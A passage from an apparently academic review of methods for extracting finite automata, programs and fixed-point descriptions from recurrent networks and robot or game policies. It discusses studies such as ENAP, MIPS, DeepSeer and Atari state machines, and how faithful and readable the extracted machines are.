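Each transition stores the average action that the robot took there. This is too coarse for precise movement, so a second network adds a correction:

action = average action for the transition + correction(state, features, average action)

When ENAP learns from demonstrations, it alternates between rebuilding the machine and training the correction network together with the layers that compute the features.

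Pan and colleagues compared ENAP with several policies on simulated tasks. ENAP, trained on the same demonstrations as the others, stacked two cubes in 76.0% of attempts and inserted a peg in 63.2%. The best of the other policies reached 73.6% and 53.1%. When they built ENAP from the runs of an expert policy and reused that policy's image layers, it performed about as well as the expert, with 98.8% against 98.3% on the cubes and 85.6% against 86.7% on the peg.

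ENAP was also built from FLOWER, a large policy that follows instructions given in words. On a five-stage task whose later steps depend on earlier ones, FLOWER completed all five stages in 15.9% of attempts, and ENAP did so in 28.2%.

On a real robot, ENAP assembled Lego bricks in 88% of attempts, compared with 59% for π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy with about 150 times as many parameters. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because the percentages for all three real-world tasks are consistent with 17 attempts per task, which would mean 15 successes against 10 here.

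The machines show recognisable phases. In the Lego task, one state corresponds to grasping a brick and branches according to where the brick started. Another corresponds to aligning the brick and loops so that the robot can try again until the camera image looks right for insertion. A language model chose state names such as "Hold" from representative images, so the names are interpretations and not part of what ENAP learned.

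ENAP trains the recurrent network whose hidden states define these machines, so they should not be read as descriptions of an existing policy's memory. Different image encoders also produced different machines for the same peg task. The preprint version of *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) accepts this, since it judges an abstraction by how well the final policy performs. The machine is also an incomplete account of ENAP's own behaviour, because the correction network remains as hard to read as any other network.

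### Networks designed for extraction

A network designed for extraction can match its extracted machine much more closely. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, train controllers that move around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. When a controller reads a symbol, it multiplies its hidden state by that symbol's matrix and applies no squashing function. In one version, every column of each matrix adds up to 1, so the hidden state is a probability distribution over discrete states. Extracting the machine then only requires keeping the most probable next state for each pair of state and symbol.

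The training data record what an expert program read, wrote and did, but not its internal states. A controller trained on 25 such records, all of adding binary numbers with at most three digits, learned to add numbers with 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Papazov and colleagues prove that machines extracted from their trained controllers follow the expert's algorithm exactly on inputs of any length. Their proofs for the neural controllers themselves rely on further assumptions about stability, which they support with experiments. The task is easier than control from images in one respect, because every observation is already a symbol from a small alphabet.

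## Can people understand the extracted machine better than the network?

Small size, faithfulness and understandability are separate properties of an extracted machine, although researchers often treat a small machine as understandable and a faithful one as an explanation. The two-state machine that we extracted earlier by ignoring q was small, but it disagreed with the network on about a quarter of strings. A prefix tree with a state for every string tried so far is faithful on those strings, but it has too many states to read easily.

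A machine can also be small and faithful without being understandable. Suppose we delete the columns headed "0s so far" and "1s so far" from the table of the running example, leaving four letters with arrows and outputs. You could still use the table to check 0110, or a hundred other strings, without noticing that the machine tests for even counts. Extraction gives us only this table, and someone has to work out the missing columns.

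Hou and Zhou, in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, argue that automata are interpretable by definition. One definition they adopt requires only that a person can consistently predict the model's output, which people can do for an automaton by following its transitions, without any arithmetic. Another requires that a person can understand the cause of a decision. They consider the two definitions consistent, but a bare transition table meets the first definition and arguably doesn't meet the second.

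### How minimisation can mislead

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found it very hard to work out what the states of a minimal machine were for. Their machines were extracted by the quantised bottleneck method, which two of the researchers had helped to develop. Minimisation preserves a machine's behaviour without regard to what its states mean to a reader. In one minimal Pong machine, four game images that look unrelated to a person all led into the same state.

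They therefore went back to the unminimised machines and looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. This table covers seven Atari games, with the smaller of two bottleneck settings. Minimisation did not change the score in any of these games.

| Game | States before | Decision points before | States after | Decision points after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
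| Pong | 383 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bowling | 608 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 2,167 | 46 | 16 | 16 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 30 | 30 |

The Boxing machine never branches before minimisation, but after it every state is a decision point. For example, a policy might always play up, down, up, stop and see a different image at each step. Its unminimised machine is a line of four states. The two "up" states have never received the same image, so their recorded transitions don't conflict and minimisation can merge them. The merged state leads to "down" after one image and to "stop" after another, so the policy appears to check the screen before choosing.

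The same effect may explain why the interpretations of Pong in two studies differ so much. Koul and colleagues concluded from a minimal machine that the policy needs no memory. The unminimised machine in the table has no decision points, which suggests that the policy needs no observations. If almost every moment of the game has its own memory code and its own observation code, either code is enough to predict the next action, so the recorded play fits both interpretations. To choose between them, we would have to combine the memory from one moment with the image from another and see what the network does.

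The empty cells in the transition table, discussed in the previous section, can also make a minimised machine less faithful. This probably happened in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task that varies from run to run, where minimisation cut one machine from 1,389 states to 19 and its score dropped from 204.9 to 147.

### Drawing the large machine

Thousands of states are still too many to look at, so Danesh and colleagues simplified the drawing without changing the machine:

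- They replaced each run of states without a branch with a single arrow, labelled with its length.
- They unrolled loops that the policy goes round only once per visit, because such loops look like decisions but are not.
- They combined parallel arrows between the same two states into one, labelled with the number of observations.
- They also collapsed the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. A person has to mark where these periods begin and end.

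For a second Pong machine, with 384 states, this left one decision point. The machine reached it at the start of each round and then entered one of three loops.

To find out what the choice depended on, they compared pairs of images that led to different loops. Their method, called differential attention, gives each pixel i a share Sᵢ of the difference between the two images' codes:

Σᵢ Sᵢ = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

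Here o₁ and o₂ are the images and f is one of the encoder's outputs before rounding. In Pong, the largest shares fell on the ball and the tips of the paddles. The two images were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy used this difference to pick a loop. Someone who saw only the map of these shares might wrongly conclude that the policy was tracking the ball to plan its shot.

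### Does the decision matter?

Danesh and colleagues used a procedure they call functional pruning to test whether choices like this one affected the score. At each decision point, they removed the least used branch, sent the machine down the most used one instead, and ran the game again. If the score held up, they left the branch out and moved on to the next.

Removing every decision point did not lower the score in any of the seven games, with either bottleneck setting. Each policy could therefore play a fixed sequence of actions and ignore the screen. Policies trained with another algorithm, R2D2, scored far higher in some games (about 381,000 instead of 2,580 in Seaquest), but all their decision points could be removed too.

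This result weakens explanations based on attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output but can't show whether that output matters. In Pong, the highlighted pixels influenced the network's choice, but the choice made no difference to the score.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already found that researchers rarely check what they infer from saliency maps. Of 46 claims about game-playing agents based on such maps, only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, that agents learn to aim the ball at a gap in the wall of bricks. A map did highlight the gap, but when they mirrored the wall to put the gap on the other side, the highlighting did not follow it in the same way.

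Functional pruning has limits too. A pruned machine may choose different actions from the network, so it describes the network less faithfully, though we can still learn something about the task from it. The games were also deterministic, like those in the previous section, so a fixed sequence of moves was enough to play them. Danesh and colleagues reply that a network need not learn such a sequence, and most of theirs did respond to observations before pruning. When they tried randomised Atari games, different runs shared few states and the machines were hard to analyse.

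The method gave its clearest explanations on two simple control tasks that do vary. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, the pruned machine kept two decision points. It pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a positive threshold, then pushes right until the pole's velocity and angle trigger another switch. It still scored the full 500. In Acrobot, where a motor must swing up a two-part arm, the machine alternates between two directions of force to build momentum. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, pruning removed only 11 of one machine's 195 decision points.

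Size is therefore a poor measure of how readable a machine is. The pruned Breakout machine has 2,365 states, but they form a straight line that we can describe in a sentence, while the transitions in the eight-state version are tangled. But knowing that a policy follows a fixed list of moves doesn't tell us why those moves work. Danesh and colleagues also judged readability themselves rather than testing it on other people.

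### Two states for film reviews

It is easier to give states a meaning directly when the inputs are text, because every transition is labelled with a word rather than an image, as in the Atari machines. Hou and Zhou trained small networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They grouped the hidden states into two clusters and combined all the words that cause the same transition into a "word class".

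The classes were easy to recognise. Words leading to the second state included "wonderful", "excellent" and "flawless" when that state was accepting, and "dullest", "boring" and "worst" when it was rejecting. There were exceptions, such as "painful" and "annoyingly", which led to the accepting state. The published lists contain only words that Hou and Zhou sorted as positive or negative. They don't show where words like "the" and "film" led, though such words make up most of a review and must also cause transitions.

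The machine was readable, but it did not match the network closely. The best type of network classified 81.8% of reviews correctly, and machines extracted from it agreed with the network on 75% to 78% of reviews, depending on the clustering method. Random guessing between the two answers would give 50% agreement. Hou and Zhou built the machines from the same 200 test reviews they used to measure agreement, so agreement on new reviews could be lower.

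Some of the disagreement is probably unavoidable when the machine has only two states. Each word can set the state regardless of what it was before, leave it unchanged, or switch it to the other one. The final answer therefore depends only on the last word that set the state and any switches after it. If "boring" always leads to the rejecting state, a review with ten compliments that ends on "boring" would be classified as negative. A network that takes the whole review into account would often classify it as positive.

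Hou and Zhou improved accuracy by letting five machines vote. With the best network and clustering method, the vote classified 85.0% of reviews correctly, compared with an average of 74.0% for a single machine. But a reader then has to understand five machines, each extracted from a different network.

### A controlled study with people

In *DeepSeer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether extracted states help people. Their tool compresses a network's hidden states to 20 dimensions, groups them into 40 clusters, and draws the clusters as a state diagram. Clicking on a state shows the words and phrases that often accompany it. The tool also colours each word in a text by the answer the network would give if the text stopped there.

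The participants were 28 graduate students with some experience of machine learning. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple model around it and scoring each word. Each participant worked with one of two 256-unit GRU networks. One network detected insincere questions on Quora, and the other sorted news articles into four topics.

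Participants had 30 minutes to explore the network and describe its behaviour, strengths and faults. They then had ten minutes to explain five of its mistakes. These are the averages per person:

| Measure | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five mistakes | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for a mistake | 4.9 | 2.1 |
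| Words wrongly blamed for a mistake | 0.9 | 3.5 |

All four differences are statistically significant. Some DeepSeer users also noticed patterns over time that a list of important words can't show. One explained that "football" led the network towards sport, but "UK" then moved it to a state for world news, where it got stuck. But DeepSeer users reported a higher mental load, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 4 for LIME.

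These are large effects for a small study, but we can't attribute them to the state diagram, because the LIME group also lacked the summaries of common patterns and the word-by-word predictions. Those predictions don't need discrete states, since they come from applying the network's output rule after every word. All 14 DeepSeer users found the predictions useful, while 11 found the diagram useful and four found it at least slightly overwhelming. LIME also isn't designed to describe a network's overall behaviour, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

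The scoring may also have favoured DeepSeer. Two of the researchers worked out the correct explanations for the mistakes, partly by inspecting the hidden states, and also graded the answers. DeepSeer users often mentioned states, so the graders could have been able to tell which tool they had used.

The study also gives some evidence that an extracted machine can be less faithful to the network without being less useful. The 40 states reproduced the network's answer on 97% of test questions from Quora but only 86% of the news articles, yet DeepSeer users explained an average of 4.3 mistakes in each task. With about seven people per group, this is only suggestive. The fidelity score also seems to measure only whether the cluster of the last hidden state gives the right answer. Nobody appears to have tested whether the arrows in the diagram predict the next state, although participants relied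 on them.

### How much evidence from people is there?

Studies like this are rare. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found 128 (0.7%) that tested their method on people. This figure is probably too low, because their search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", the phrase in DeepSeer's abstract, so it would probably have missed that paper. But even if the true number were ten times as high, 93% of the papers would have no such test. Suh and colleagues also cite a smaller review of explainable reinforcement learning, in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing.

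Asking people whether they like a diagram doesn't show how well they understand it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a study in which 20 people used two summaries of how a team of agents behaves, a set of graphs of abstract states and a new format that showed how the agents coordinate. People answered questions better with the new format but hardly preferred it, possibly because the graphs looked like familiar flowcharts. An extracted machine also looks like a flowchart, so people may overestimate how well they understand it.

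A stronger study would give different groups different parts of the tool. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, with 124 people and two kinds of explanation for an agent in a strategy game. Only the group that received both understood the agent significantly better than the control group. In a similar test of DeepSeer, one group would have everything except the diagram. Another could have a diagram from an untrained network, to check that people learn about the trained network and don't just find a plausible story.

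### Do the labels describe the memory?

People are most at risk of accepting a plausible but wrong explanation when they name the states. DeepSeer labels a state with the words that often accompany it, and Hou and Zhou infer its meaning from the words that lead to it. Both approaches favour the latest word. Kolen showed that hidden states cluster by recent input even in an untrained network, so a state could have a sensible list of words before the network had learned anything. The list reflects the most recent input, which may differ from the information the network still holds ten words later.

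An example from Wang and colleagues shows how easily a label can turn into an unsupported explanation. They imagine a developer whose network wrongly approves a toxic comment. As the network reads the comment, its prediction changes from negative to positive at the word "quarters". The developer finds that 27 of the 28 training comments with this word are positive, and concludes that the network has learned a false association. But 92% of all training comments are positive, so we would expect about 26 of any 28 to be positive. The word may still have caused the error, but these counts are very weak evidence that it did.

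Another approach is to choose the labels first. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policy graphs, which group situations into states according to which statements about the environment are true or false. Every state therefore has a readable label from the start. However, the states come from a person's choice of statements rather than from the network's memory, so the graph leaves out anything the network stores that no statement covers.

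The developer can test a label by changing the input or the hidden state. She could replace "quarters" with another noun and see whether the prediction still changes. Or, if a state is labelled "the comment contains an insult", she could take a polite comment, replace the hidden state halfway through with the centre of that state's cluster, and let the network read the rest. If the label is right, the network should tend to classify the comment as toxic. If the state recorded only that the last word was an insult, the effect should fade within a few words.

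Researchers have done this kind of test on single units, for example by holding the sentiment unit at a fixed value while a network generated reviews. Neither Hou and Zhou nor Wang and colleagues report such a test for their labelled states.

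## What happens when the extracted machine is itself too large to read?

An extracted machine can be correct, minimal and faithful to the network and still have too many states to read. The running example needs four states to track two yes-or-no facts, and tracking k independent facts of this kind takes 2^k states.

Suppose the alphabet has k letters, and a string belongs to the language if it contains an even number of each. A network built like the p and q network can recognise this language with one unit per letter.

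| Letters | Units in the network | States in the minimal DFA | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

At one transition per second, it would take almost three hours to read the machine for ten letters and about eight months to read the one for twenty. Minimisation can't shrink either machine, because no two of its states are equivalent. For any two states, if we append one copy of each letter whose count is odd in the first, the machine will accept from the first but not from the second. L* doesn't help either, since its table needs a different row for every state. In this case, the network's twenty units are easier to read than the machine extracted from them.

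The number of states grows the same way when facts have more than two values. Karpathy and colleagues found cells that track line position, quotation and indentation. If lines have up to 80 characters and indentation has six levels, a machine that tracks all three facts needs up to 80 × 2 × 6 = 960 states. Each fact is easy to understand on its own, but all three are hard to find in a diagram with 960 circles.

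### Splitting the state into variables

The description becomes short again if we factor the state, which means describing it with several variables, each with its own update rule, instead of listing every combination of their values. For the twenty-letter language, we keep one bit per letter, flip it whenever that letter arrives, and accept if every bit is 0. These rules define the same machine as the table with 21 million transitions.

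Factoring helps only if each rule is simple. If the new value of one bit depended irregularly on all twenty old bits, its rule could need a table with a million rows for each letter. Some machines probably have no useful variables. The random ten-state DFA that Giles and colleagues recovered from their networks is a likely example, and a plain table is its best description.

A machine can also have more than one good set of variables. In the running example, we could replace the bit for the 1s with one that records whether the string's length is odd. A 0 then flips both bits, a 1 flips only the length bit, and the machine still accepts when both are 0. The two versions accept the same strings, so we can't tell from the network's answers which pair of facts it stores, if it stores either pair separately.

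### How MIPS turns a network into a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this kind of factoring. Their system, MIPS, trains a recurrent network on a task and converts it into a short Python program in four steps:

1. Search for the smallest network that solves the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. Rewrite the network in simpler coordinates.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and look for bits or integers that label them.
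4. Find a short formula for each variable's update and for the output.

As described earlier, a linear network can be rewritten in any coordinates without changing its behaviour. So in the second step, MIPS chooses coordinates in which the variables affect each other as little as possible, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

The change of coordinates can determine whether the program is readable. One network learned to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without the change, MIPS produced a program with five variables that started at values such as 198 and 483, and most of the updates mixed several variables and a large constant. With the change, the program stored the latest number, shifted the previous four by one place, and added all five. An extracted program can therefore be as hard to follow as a large state diagram, even if it is only a few lines long.

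Binary addition is a good example of the third and fourth steps. The network reads two binary numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, and outputs the digits of the sum. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. One bit is the digit to output and the other is the carry. If x and y are the digits just read, the program's rules are:

output = 1 if an odd number of carry, x and y are 1, and 0 otherwise

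new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, and 0 otherwise

Both rules use the old carry. Here they add 6 (110) and 7 (111):

| Step | x and y | Old carry | Output | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs from bottom to top are 1101, which is 13. A state diagram of the same machine has four states and 16 transitions, and a reader could follow all of them without recognising addition. The program also shows that neither rule uses the old output bit, so the network only has to remember the carry. We could only presume this about the base-4 adder that Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained.

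For integers, MIPS uses the positions of the clusters. Suppose a network has one unit and its hidden states lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so each value equals 1.5 × n + 0.2, where n is 1, 2, 4 or 5. In several dimensions, the clusters lie on a slanted grid, and MIPS looks for its directions and spacing in a similar way.

A formula in an integer variable n also covers values that don't appear in the recorded states. No recorded state corresponds to n = 3, so a transition table would have no row for it, but the formula still applies. This is useful if the network follows the same formula at n = 3, which the recorded states can't confirm.

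### Where MIPS fails

MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks that a network had learned with 100% accuracy. Michaud and colleagues excluded tasks on which training fell short of that. The networks were also small. Sixteen of the tasks needed only one hidden unit, and the largest network had 81.

MIPS's failures show that it works on only a narrow range of problems. It solved addition in base 2 but not in any base from 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It found the parity of the last two and the last three bits, but not of the last four.

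The growth in states may explain the last of these. To label 2^b clusters with b bits, MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are (2^b)! assignments, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. The minimal machine for the parity of the last four bits has 16 states, so it needs four bits. Michaud and colleagues found that the clusters in some networks form a parallelogram, or its equivalent in more dimensions, in which case their positions could supply the labels without a search. In other networks the clusters look more random.

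They give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, the hidden states are close to a grid but noisy, so the transition table contains a few wrong integers. A person could still see the pattern, but MIPS needs a formula that fits every entry. Other networks, including those trained to find the most frequent number so far, store information in continuous variables, and rounding destroys it.

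When MIPS succeeds, the extracted program can support proofs that are infeasible for the network. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the extracted adder is correct for all binary numbers, including those outside the test set. This proof applies to the program, and the evidence that the network does the same thing is still that both were right on the test data.

### Scores instead of yes-or-no answers

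We can also make a machine smaller by letting it calculate with numbers. A weighted automaton has a matrix for each symbol, a starting vector α and a final vector β, and it gives a string w₁w₂…wₙ the score

f(w) = α A(w₁) A(w₂) … A(wₙ) β

If α and every row of every matrix have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the machine is an ordinary deterministic one, and the vector shows its current state. If the entries are probabilities, the machine is a probabilistic automaton, and the vector gives the probability of being in each state.

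Other weights can greatly reduce the number of states. For the running example, let α and β both be (1, 1). Reading a 0 flips the sign of the first number, and reading a 1 flips the sign of the second. The score is 2 if both counts are even, 0 if exactly one is odd, and −2 if both are odd, so we accept a string when its score is greater than 1. This machine has two states instead of four, and the same construction for the twenty-letter language needs 20 states instead of about a million.

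There is a test for how small a weighted automaton can be. It uses the Hankel matrix, which resembles the observation table of L* but contains scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Part of the matrix for the running example looks like this:

| Prefix | Alone | Followed by 0 | Followed by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 01 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A DFA needs four states because the four rows are different. But only two rows are independent, so the matrix has rank 2: the row for 1 is the negative of the row for 0, and the row for 01 is the negative of the first row. Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud state the general theorem in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from RNNs via iterative partitioning and spectral learning*. A weighted automaton can compute a function exactly if the full matrix has finite rank, and that rank is the smallest number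 of states the automaton can have.

This saving does little for readability, however. The two-state machine is the p and q network in different notation. With twenty letters, its memory is a vector of twenty numbers. As Wickramasinghe and colleagues note, earlier research showed that weighted automata are equivalent to second-order recurrent networks without a squashing function. Such an automaton is easier to analyse than a GRU because it is linear, but its states are the same as the network's units. We can interpret it as moving among discrete states only if the weights are probabilities or something close to them.

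Several researchers have extended L* to weighted automata. Okudono and colleagues (2020) use regression to relate the network's hidden states to the state vectors of the proposed automaton, and use that relation to guide the search for counterexamples. Wickramasinghe and colleagues propose using counterexamples to expand the Hankel matrix while partitioning the hidden states, but they have not yet tested this.

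### Film reviews and a 20,995-word vocabulary

A machine extracted from a natural language model can be too large to read even if it has few states, because each word is a symbol and the transition table needs a column for each symbol. L* also has to examine every state's prefix followed by every symbol. With two states and a vocabulary of 20,995 words, that is about 42,000 strings for each suffix in L*'s observation table.

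Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, avoided this by leaving the words out of the machine. They trained LSTM and GRU networks with 512 units to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and grouped the hidden states with k-means. They then represented each review as a list of cluster numbers followed by the correct label, and built a probabilistic automaton from these lists with a version of Alergia, the state-merging algorithm also used in Lexpop.

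The Rotten Tomatoes collection had the 20,995-word vocabulary, and the IMDB collection had a stated vocabulary of 388,441 words. The IMDB figure must describe a larger collection than the one used in the experiment, since the 3,730 training reviews had at most 50 words each, or at most 186,500 words in total. On both collections, the L* method of Weiss and colleagues timed out after 400 seconds, and their weighted version also failed.

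With the same time limit, the probabilistic automata agreed with the LSTM and GRU networks on 93% and 92% of the Rotten Tomatoes test reviews, and on 95% and 86% of those from IMDB. The number of states depended heavily on the number of clusters. These figures are for the GRU networks:

| Clusters | States, Rotten Tomatoes | States, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 11 | 46 |
| 6 | 18 | 46 |
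| 8 | 12 | 567 |
| 10 | 48 | 1,505 |

The larger IMDB machines were not reliably more faithful than the small ones, and fidelity fell at some steps as the number of clusters increased. Dong and colleagues suspect that the merging algorithm failed to find a compact machine for such a complicated network.

The fidelity scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. To classify a review, we first have to run the network on it, convert the network's hidden states into cluster numbers and give those to the automaton. The automaton therefore never computes how a word changes the hidden state, which is the hard part. The network also calculates its answer from the final hidden state alone, so the cluster of that state already contains much of the answer.

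In the smallest machines, the prediction depends only on the last cluster in the review. The algorithm merges two states only if they end in the same symbol. With two clusters there are five symbols (the start, the two clusters and the two labels), so a machine with five states must have exactly one for each symbol. We could replace such a machine with a table that gives one answer for each cluster.

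A program can still use a machine that is too large for a person to read. Dong and colleagues used their automata to detect adversarial texts, which are texts altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. These texts usually fall just across the boundary between two answers, so the automaton's prediction should be less certain for them. They measured how well this separates altered texts from normal ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the GRU trained on IMDB, an automaton with 567 states scored 0.93 and one with five states scored 0.70.

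### A matrix for every word

In *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept each word in the machine as a matrix of the probabilities of moving from one cluster to another. They used 40 clusters for an LSTM that sorted news titles into seven topics, with a vocabulary of 20,317 words, and 20 clusters for an LSTM that detected toxic comments.

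The news machine has only 40 states, but each word's matrix has 1,600 entries, which makes about 32.5 million in total. The training data can't fill them all. Wei and colleagues estimate that about half of the words occur no more than twice, and a word that occurs twice can fill at most two of its matrix's 40 rows. Of everything they tried, the way they filled the empty rows affected fidelity most. The table shows the share of test texts on which the automaton chose the same class as the network. Each of its last two rows adds a change to the method in the row above.

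| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Leave missing rows at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Give every next state the same probability | 60% | 86% |
| Copy from similar states, or stay in place | 80% | 91% |
| Add an extra chance of staying in place for every word | 82% | 92% |
| Also record runs on altered sentences | 84% | 94% |

Unlike the automata of Dong and colleagues, this one predicts the network's answer from the text itself, so 84% for seven topics is harder to achieve than a comparison with the film review scores suggests. But much of the machine consists of guesses about transitions that nobody observed, and the extra chance of staying in place isn't based on the network's behaviour either. Adding that chance improved agreement on the class but moved the automaton's probabilities further from the network's. This helps the automaton predict the class, but doesn't make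 it a better description of the network's memory.

The choice of what to cluster is a more basic limitation. Wei and colleagues clustered the network's output probabilities after each word, not its hidden states. Two hidden states that produce the same output probabilities therefore always share a cluster, even if they store different information. This method could easily miss the unit for singular subjects that Lakretz and colleagues found.

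To make the 32.5 million entries readable, Wei and colleagues calculate each word's influence score, the average change it makes to the probability of each class. Suppose the machine spends half its time in a state where "sport" has a probability of 0.9 and half in one where it has 0.1. If "coach" always leads to the first state, it adds nothing when the machine is already there and 0.8 when the machine is in the second state, so its influence on "sport" is 0.4.

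The highest-scoring words mostly fit their categories, such as "stocks" and "dollar" for business and "disease" and "cancer" for health, although "crackers" also scored highly for health. Comparing the matrices of similar words led to predictions that could be tested on the network. "Exercise" and "sports" are close in meaning but have different matrices. The network classified "exercise helps her age swimmingly" as health with 98.9% probability. Replacing "exercise" with "sports" changed the classification to sport, with 92.7% probability.

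This is good evidence about how the network treats the two words. But the influence score averages over all the states, so it can't show how a word's effect depends on what came before. The resulting explanation is a list of important words that doesn't include the states.

### State-space models, transformers and looped models

Most of these results come from LSTMs, GRUs and small purpose-built networks, and there is less evidence for newer designs. Fishell and colleagues, whose proof about Moore machines appears in the first section, also examined the hidden states of a trained state-space model. The model reproduced every output on the test sequences of one controller benchmark, but its hidden states overlapped instead of forming a separate group for each state of the controller. The clusters matched the true states with a score of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

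That result doesn't show that extraction would fail. Fishell and colleagues clustered the hidden states on their first two principal components, which can omit the information that separates two states. They also used the classic linear model rather than Mamba, and they did not try to extract a machine.

Transformers don't have a single hidden state of fixed size, but L* needs only a system that can be queried about strings. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) used queries and counterexamples to extract Moore machines from transformers trained on regular languages. The extracted machine can show which language a transformer has learned, but not how the transformer stores the states.

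A DFA that recognises nested brackets needs a new state for each level of nesting. A tree automaton stays the same size at any depth because it treats the string as a tree, with each opening bracket linked to its closing one, and applies the same few rules at every level as it works up from the leaves. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) uses a version of L* for trees to extract such an automaton from a small transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets.

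The size of the extracted machine depended on whether the algorithm used the transformer's answers on unbalanced strings. The first version treated all of these strings as rejected and produced a two-state machine, which gave the correct grammar for balanced brackets. The second version used the transformer's actual answers and produced a machine with 53 states and 259 rules. The transformer had accepted the string in 9,535 of 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings. These queries were not a random sample, so the figures don't give an overall error rate, but they show that the two-state machine describes the intended language and not the one the transformer accepts.

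Some recent language models pass a hidden state through the same layers several times before they produce a word, which makes them partly recurrent. None of the studies described here extracted a machine from such a model. The extraction methods would need to change, because no new symbols arrive while the model loops, so the transitions have no obvious labels. The next state may also depend on everything the model has stored about the earlier text, which a finite machine would have to include in its states or treat as part of the input.

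## When does a continuous description explain more than discrete states?

Some extracted machines are large because the network stores a continuous quantity, such as how favourable a review has been so far. The number of states depends on how finely we divide that quantity, even though the rule that updates it may fit on one line. The main alternative to extraction is to treat the network as a dynamical system, as Kolen urged, and describe how its hidden state moves and where it settles.

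### Finding where the hidden state stops

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, start from the places where the hidden state stands still. If we hold the input x at a constant value, usually zero, a fixed point is a hidden state that the update rule leaves unchanged, so g(h, x) = h. To find such points, they minimise half the squared speed of the hidden state:

K(h) = ½ |g(h, x) − h|²

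K is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, so a standard optimisation program can look for fixed points by adjusting h to reduce K. (Their networks run in continuous time, where the speed is the rate of change of h, but the method is the same.) The program starts from many hidden states that the network visited during its task. It finds both stable and unstable fixed points, whereas running the network until it settles would find only the stable ones. It also finds slow points, where K is small but not zero and the hidden state barely moves over the length of a task.

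If the hidden state differs from a fixed point by a small vector d, one update changes d to roughly Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes of g at that point. This approximation is called linearisation. Along an eigenvector of J, each update multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue λ, so k updates multiply it by λᵏ. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps the displacement takes to shrink or grow by a factor of about 2.7.

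| Size of λ | Time constant (steps) | What happens to a small displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.6 | It vanishes almost at once |
| 0.99 | 100 | It fades slowly |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | It outlasts most texts |
| 1 | unlimited | It stays as it is |
| 2 | 1.4 | It grows quickly |

In the tanh network from the running example, reading a 0 replaces the second unit, q, with tanh(2q). If we keep feeding in 0s, q has fixed points at 0.96, 0 and −0.96. The outer two are stable because their eigenvalue is 0.17, and the middle one is unstable because its eigenvalue is 2. The stable points are the two values of the bit that tracks the 1s, and the unstable point is the boundary between them.

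Fixed-point analysis can therefore lead to a discrete description. Sussillo and Barak trained a network with 1,000 units to remember three bits. A brief pulse could set each bit to 1 or −1. They searched from 600 hidden states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The remaining 16 were saddles, which attract the hidden state in every direction but one and send it along that direction to one of two memories. As the researchers made a pulse stronger, the hidden state passed closer to a saddle and then switched to the other memory. A machine with eight states describes this network well, but it doesn't explain why a weak pulse has no lasting effect.

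### A running score

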